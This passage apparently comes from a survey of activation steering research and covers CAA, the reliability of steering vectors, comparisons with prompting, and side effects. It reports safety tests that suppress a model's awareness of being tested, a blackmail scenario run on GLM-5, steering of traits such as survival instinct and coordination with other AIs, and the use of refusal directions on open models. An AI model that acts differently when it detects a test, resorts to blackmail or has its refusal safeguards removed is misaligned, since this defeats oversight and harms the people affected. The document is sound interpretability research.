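Team Shard's clearest descendant is contrastive activation addition (CAA), whose paper Turner co-wrote and which averages over many contrast pairs instead of using one. In late 2026, *REVEAL*, by Du, Wang and colleagues, built on CAA to steer open models that carry out long tasks with software tools. The researchers recorded a stronger model's successful and failed attempts at the same tasks and ran these records through the smaller model. They computed a steering vector from the differences in the smaller model's activations and added it before each of that model's responses. They used an adaptation of CAA as one baseline, and their own method refines the choice of which moments to compare.

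At Google DeepMind, Turner and others also tried steering Gemini models. They trained their vectors by gradient descent because early evidence suggested that CAA did not carry over to Gemini 1.5. This work kept the basic intervention but gave up the feature that Team Shard had claimed as new, which was computing the vectors without training them.

The refusal work is less directly connected to Team Shard. Nina Panickssery, who had led the CAA paper under the name Nina Rimsky, co-wrote the refusal paper, and its method, like CAA, takes a difference between average activations. But Nanda recalls that the project began as an attempt to trace the mechanism behind refusal, and that Arditi came up with the steering result as a fallback. Nanda already considered it standard wisdom that most concepts correspond to single directions. Team Shard's work was one of several sources for that view, along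 with work on word vectors and image models.

The refusal paper probably did more than Team Shard's own to spread the technique. Nanda reports that it has more than 400 citations and inspired at least some research at every frontier lab. Hobbyists have also applied an adaptation of its method to thousands of open models. He attributes much of the paper's success to its striking application. Team Shard's demonstrations with weddings and "Love" minus "Hate" were less striking.

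Team Shard's influence on other work is harder to establish. Turner's group at Google DeepMind wrote that activation engineering had inspired ReFT, a method for fine-tuning models through their activations. The group was describing its own influence, so its claim is weaker evidence than an acknowledgement from the people influenced.

Golden Gate Claude resembles activation addition. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into recurring features, found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and held it at a high value while the model wrote. The feature's direction came from training the autoencoder on many activations, not from a contrast pair. Turner cited the demonstration as vindication of his 2023 forecast. It supports the forecast, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic got the idea from him.

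Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) are closer to Team Shard's method. Each is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a character trait, such as sycophancy, and when it does not. That year, Anthropic also used steering in its safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing internal signals associated with recognising a test and checking whether the model then behaved worse. Steering had by then become a research tool at a leading laboratory, but its use there is little evidence that the laboratory learned it from Team Shard.

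Two papers from 2026 divide the credit differently. Du and colleagues credit RepE with the general framework, ITI with studying how models represent truth, and activation addition and CAA with building steering vectors from contrasts. They cite only CAA for the basic formula, which adds a multiple of a vector to the residual stream. Team Shard had published the same operation a year before the CAA paper appeared at a conference.

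*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) cites Team Shard for adding a vector to the residual stream. It introduces activation steering by citing five works, by Dathathri, Subramani, Ilharco, Turner and Rimsky, each with colleagues, and lists RepE among the applications. The five include task arithmetic, although that method changes weights, not activations. In 2023 Turner insisted on this distinction, while Steinhardt thought it made little difference.

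## Does steering work reliably?

Averaged across inputs, steering vectors usually move a model's behaviour in the intended direction. But the effect varies widely between inputs, and for some behaviours, steering has the opposite effect on almost half of them. The effect also carries over unevenly to new prompts and to free-form writing. Simple vectors steer less well than a good prompt does. Some newer, trained methods have a stronger effect than prompting but also do more damage. Most of this evidence comes from models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and from successors to activation addition, not the original method.

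### Averaging over hundreds of pairs

Rimsky and colleagues designed contrastive activation addition (CAA) because Team Shard's method failed for some behaviours and was sensitive to the wording of prompts. CAA has four steps.

1. Collect hundreds of questions with two possible answers, A and B, one of which shows the behaviour.
2. Run the model on each question twice, once followed by the letter of each answer, and record the residual stream at that letter.
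3. Subtract the two recordings for each question and average the differences.
4. Add a multiple of the result at every token position after the user's prompt.

The two versions of a question differ by one letter, so nearly everything unrelated to the choice of answer cancels out.

The researchers tested seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat, including corrigibility (accepting correction or change) and myopia (preferring a smaller reward now). The table shows the probability that the 13-billion-parameter model gave to the answer showing the behaviour, averaged over 50 new questions per behaviour. The prompt was a system prompt (a standing instruction) asking for the behaviour.

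| Behaviour | Neither | Vector | Prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 22% | 39% | 34% | 54% |
| Corrigibility | 57% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
| Hallucination | 54% | 78% | 52% | 87% |
| Myopia | 49% | 66% | 81% | 94% |
| Survival instinct | 35% | 63% | 52% | 78% |
| Sycophancy | 63% | 60% | 67% | 63% |
| Refusal | 78% | 86% | 95% | 92% |

The vector worked better than the prompt for four behaviours and worse for three, and combining them worked best for five. Adding the sycophancy vector made sycophantic answers slightly less likely in this test, although Rimsky and colleagues concluded that CAA steers all seven behaviours consistently.

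They also had GPT-4 rate free-form answers from the 7-billion-parameter model. At the strength they used when comparing CAA with fine-tuning, adding the vector raised the scores for five behaviours and subtracting it lowered them, as intended. Refusal barely changed, and the score for coordinating with other AIs rose either way.

The paper reports little harm to general knowledge. On a test with two options per question, the unsteered model gave the right answer an average probability of 63%, and steering changed this to between 57% and 65%. The lowest figure came from subtracting the hallucination vector. Since guessing would give 50%, that drop removed almost half of the model's advantage over chance.

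### The same vector on different inputs

A steering vector's average effect can hide large differences between inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) applied CAA to 40 datasets, using Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen (14 billion). For each question, they measured how far the model favoured the target answer at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is positive if the vector works as intended and negative if it has the opposite effect.

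In every dataset, the slopes varied widely between questions, and some were negative. In several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes. Some behaviours hardly responded to steering.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues balanced the training questions so that A and B were the target answer equally often, but many vectors still worked better when the target was one particular letter. The favoured letter differed between datasets. Much of the variation remained unexplained.

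They also changed the prompts, for example by adding an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. Vectors that had worked well before usually still worked, but the effect was weaker on average, especially in Qwen. Vectors also transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This is a drawback for safety uses, which often aim to produce behaviour the model does not normally show.

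In *Steering off Course* (2025), Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three steering methods other than CAA on up to 36 models and found that their results also varied substantially.

### Why some behaviours are easier to steer

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for an explanation in the activations used to build the vectors. Using 36 of these behaviour datasets and the same Llama 2 model, he found two properties that predict reliable steering.

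The first is how closely the differences from individual pairs agree in direction. Braun measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In the earlier toy example, the differences (2, −1), (1, 0) and (3, 1) averaged to (2, 0), and their mean cosine similarity to that average is 0.95. The differences (2, 4), (2, −4) and (2, 0) have the same average, but their mean similarity to it is 0.63. Both sets give the same steering vector, but it describes most pairs in the second set poorly.

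The other property is how well the vector separates positive from negative examples. If the two groups overlap heavily along the vector's direction, a shift that moves one example into the positive group may leave another in the negative group.

Braun also built vectors from seven styles of training prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and datasets that were hard to steer with one style tended to be hard with the others. Rewording the training prompts is therefore unlikely to help when a behaviour is hard to steer.

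He concluded that steering fails when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. His results fit this explanation but do not establish it. Tan and colleagues had suggested that some datasets might be too small or low in quality, or might mix several behaviours under one name, and either fault could also make the differences inconsistent. Whatever the cause, users can check both properties before steering.

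### Steering against prompting

A steering vector that works may still be less useful than a written instruction. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 500 concepts, using the instruction-following 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. Each steering method learned a concept from 144 examples, half of which expressed it. The model then had to include the concept in its answers to ordinary requests.

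Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept (C), relevance to the request (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), so an answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero, so fluent text about the concept scores zero if it ignores the request. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each vector on half of the requests and tested it on the rest.

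They also measured how well each method detects a concept, using the probability that the method ranks a text containing the concept above one that doesn't.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning through activations) | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA (fine-tuning small added matrices) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained vector) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
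| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| LAT (RepE's reading method) | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The difference between averages, the calculation behind CAA, was the best of the untrained vectors but scored only about a quarter as high as prompting. The linear probe was again excellent at detection but nearly useless for steering. Prompting's score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the difference between averages scored roughly 0.2 on both.

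AxBench's test was somewhat unfair to averaging. GPT-4o mini wrote the examples that contained the concept, while Gemma wrote the others, in response to different requests. The difference between the two averages therefore included differences in author and subject, which CAA's matched pairs would have cancelled. Many of the concepts were also narrow, tied to particular words. AxBench did not test activation addition with a single pair of prompts.

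*Mind the Coherence Gap* is a smaller comparison that includes a much larger model. It tested an automatic tool for steering with features on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using ten goals with 30 prompts each. Plain prompting was best overall. Steering alone changed the behaviour less than prompting did and made answers less coherent.

### Imitating a prompt

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) tried to close the gap by imitating how a prompt changes the model's activations. They ran the same response through the model with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed some tokens' activations a lot and others hardly at all, whereas CAA adds the same vector at every position it steers.

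Their method, prompt steering replacement (PSR), replaces an activation h with

h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z.

Here z is the steering vector, α sets the overall strength, and w and b are learned parameters that determine how strongly to steer each token. If w·h + b is negative for a token, that token is not steered. Training adjusts z, w and b until the steered activations resemble the prompted ones.

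When applied at every layer, PSR beat prompting on the parts of AxBench used in the tests, by 0.871 to 0.731 on the smaller Gemma model and by 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger. On the smaller model, though, its answers were noticeably less relevant to the request. Varying the strength by token explains only part of the result. A version trained the same way, but with one fixed strength per layer, scored 0.783 and 1.053, far above the 0.178 and 0.322 scored by a plain difference between averages at one layer.

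PSR also did better than prompting at giving three models traits such as sycophancy at equal coherence, by 12 points on a Qwen model but by a point or less on two Llama models.

Results were weaker for instructions about format. On all four models tested, the version that won on AxBench followed fewer of these instructions than prompting did, for example 71.3% against 85.7% on the larger Gemma. A second version, trained to reproduce the right outputs without matching the activations, beat prompting on one of the four. Some instructions included a detail, such as the number of sections, that a vector for "use sections" cannot express. When those instructions were excluded, the second version beat prompting on three of the four models. Adding steering to a prompt worked better than the prompt alone, although it made some models less coherent.

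### The Gemini experiments

The standard of comparison changed while Turner, Kurzeja and others at Google DeepMind were trying to make Gemini 1.5 more factual. They produced their vectors with BiDPO instead of activation addition. BiDPO trains a vector so that adding it makes right answers more likely and subtracting it makes wrong answers more likely.

On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vector trained on 256 TruthfulQA questions raised the multiple-choice score by 16 percentage points. Putting the same questions in the prompt as examples raised it by only 4 points, from 74.6% to 78.8%, while LoRA raised it by 17.8 points. Training on a single question sometimes raised the score by more than 10 points. The vector also seemed to help on HaluEval, a test of whether a model can recognise made-up answers, where one score rose from 25% to 56%. On free-form TruthfulQA answers, a Gemini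 judge chose the steered model 56.6% of the time. A team inside Google preferred steering to a system prompt for its own application.

Google then updated the models, and nearly all of these advantages disappeared. Steering reached 92.6% on TruthfulQA, but prompting with 256 examples reached 95%, and LoRA did at least as well. Combining LoRA with steering no longer helped. Steered free-form answers were now slightly worse, which the researchers confirmed in blind ratings. The internal team now strongly preferred the system prompt.

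The vectors still added 17.6 points to an unsteered score of 75%, so they had not become weaker. The new models were much better at learning from examples in the prompt. The researchers later realised that the first version was unusually poor at this, which had made steering look better than it was.

The HaluEval result was wrong because someone had reversed the labels. The apparent improvement was an increase in wrong answers. The researchers concluded that the vectors had, at best, left performance on that test unchanged.

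The Gemini team also came to regard both question sets as low-quality, at least in multiple-choice form. A vector might raise the TruthfulQA score by picking up simple patterns in how the answers are written, without making the model more truthful. This doubt also applies to RepE's multiple-choice results on TruthfulQA, but less directly to ITI's main score, which came from answers the model wrote itself. The team ended the project but remained interested in vectors that act only under certain conditions.

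### What else changes

Two papers from late 2026 measure the side effects of steering more fully. In October, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma 2 models as AxBench. It measured how strongly each method made the model express a concept and how the method affected fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests, among other things. It combined eleven of these measures into a side-effect score.

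Every steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting also caused greater side effects. The all-layer version of PSR raised concept expression by 1.20 and 1.30 points on the two models, on a scale of 0 to 2, while the side-effect measures worsened by an average of 11% and 12% of their ranges. The ranking depends partly on weighting each measure equally. Someone who needs a very strong effect might accept the side effects.

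This study used matched pairs of responses to the same request, which removes the main disadvantage averaging had in AxBench, but the difference between averages still did poorly. The table shows results for the 2-billion-parameter model, using vectors built from English examples and tested on requests in English, then in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Gains and losses are in points on the 0–2 scales, and the last column shows how much of the overall improvement remained in the other languages.

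| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| PSR, all layers | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |

The averaged vector pushed the concept just as strongly in other languages, but it more than doubled the loss of relevance. Testing only for the concept would not have revealed this increase.

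In November, *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested how much CAA can change a model while keeping its loss of ability within a fixed limit. Raj used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the seven behaviours from the original CAA paper. For each behaviour and direction, he chose the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three general tests within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, even at the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval. He then tested the same setting on new questions.

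| Permitted loss | Combinations with a usable setting, out of 56 | Held up on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

The steering effect was stable, averaging 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on new ones. At the strictest limit, most failures came from lost ability. Some of these may be statistical noise, because uncertainty alone can be as large as the one-point loss allowed.

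Settings that passed at the 3-point limit could still harm skills that the three tests didn't measure. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by an average of 10 points, but because there were only 64 problems, the fall was clear in 14 of the 56 cases.

Steering had less predictable effects on free-form answers than on multiple-choice ones. On a scale of 0 to 4, sycophancy scored 1.35 with the sycophancy vector subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added. Adding and subtracting the hallucination vector both raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusals, but adding it did not increase them.

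### Larger models

Larger models may be harder to steer, at least towards false statements. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, describes a test that the author had Claude run on Google's Gemma 3 models. The models had to say what type of bird a caracara is, and the correct answer is a falcon. The steering vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" at the end of a sentence about the caracara. Smaller models said "owl" at some steering strengths while still solving simple coding problems. The larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Two more questions, tried only on the three smaller models, showed the same trend with size.

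One commenter objected that the author had tried only the simplest kind of steering, and better methods might still work on larger models. Another recommended using more layers and a wider range of questions. The author agreed that better methods deserved testing, but suspected that larger models store facts more redundantly, so one vector cannot override them. Three questions and one basic method are not enough to establish a general limit, and steering may still change a model's tone or topic even if it fails to make the model state a false fact.

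*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* describes another form of resistance, in which a model drifts off topic under steering and then returns to the user's request while the steering is still active. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did this in 3.8% of cases, compared with under 1% for smaller models. A prompt encouraging such recovery made it four times as common.

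### Do unrelated vectors have the same effect?

If a model's behaviour changes after steering, the vector's intended meaning may not be the cause, since any large disturbance to its activations might have had the same effect. This matters for safety tests like Anthropic's, which use steering to suppress a model's awareness of being tested.

The UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model from February 2026, in a scenario that tests whether the model will resort to blackmail. According to Smith's news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, vectors from unrelated contrast pairs, such as descriptions of where books were placed, changed the blackmail rate as much as vectors meant to suppress test awareness. If so, a rise in blackmail under steering would not show that recognising the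 test had made the model behave well. The summary is weak evidence for such an important result because it is AI-generated.

By contrast, *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card (a safety report published with a model) in which random control vectors had substantially smaller effects than the vector being studied. Raj compared his CAA vectors with random vectors of the same size, vectors built from shuffled labels, and random vectors that disturbed unrelated text as much as the CAA vectors did. The average effect of all three controls was close to zero.

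These controls are easier to pass than the one in the GLM-5 test, because a random direction probably corresponds to nothing the model uses, while a vector about books comes from a real difference in its activations. Raj's closest equivalent to the GLM-5 control was steering one behaviour and measuring another. The average change was about 3.6 percentage points at the most sensitive depth and at most 1.6 at the others. That suggests only modest spillover, but he used multiple-choice questions and small models. A blackmail scenario may be easier to disturb because the model takes a series of actions.
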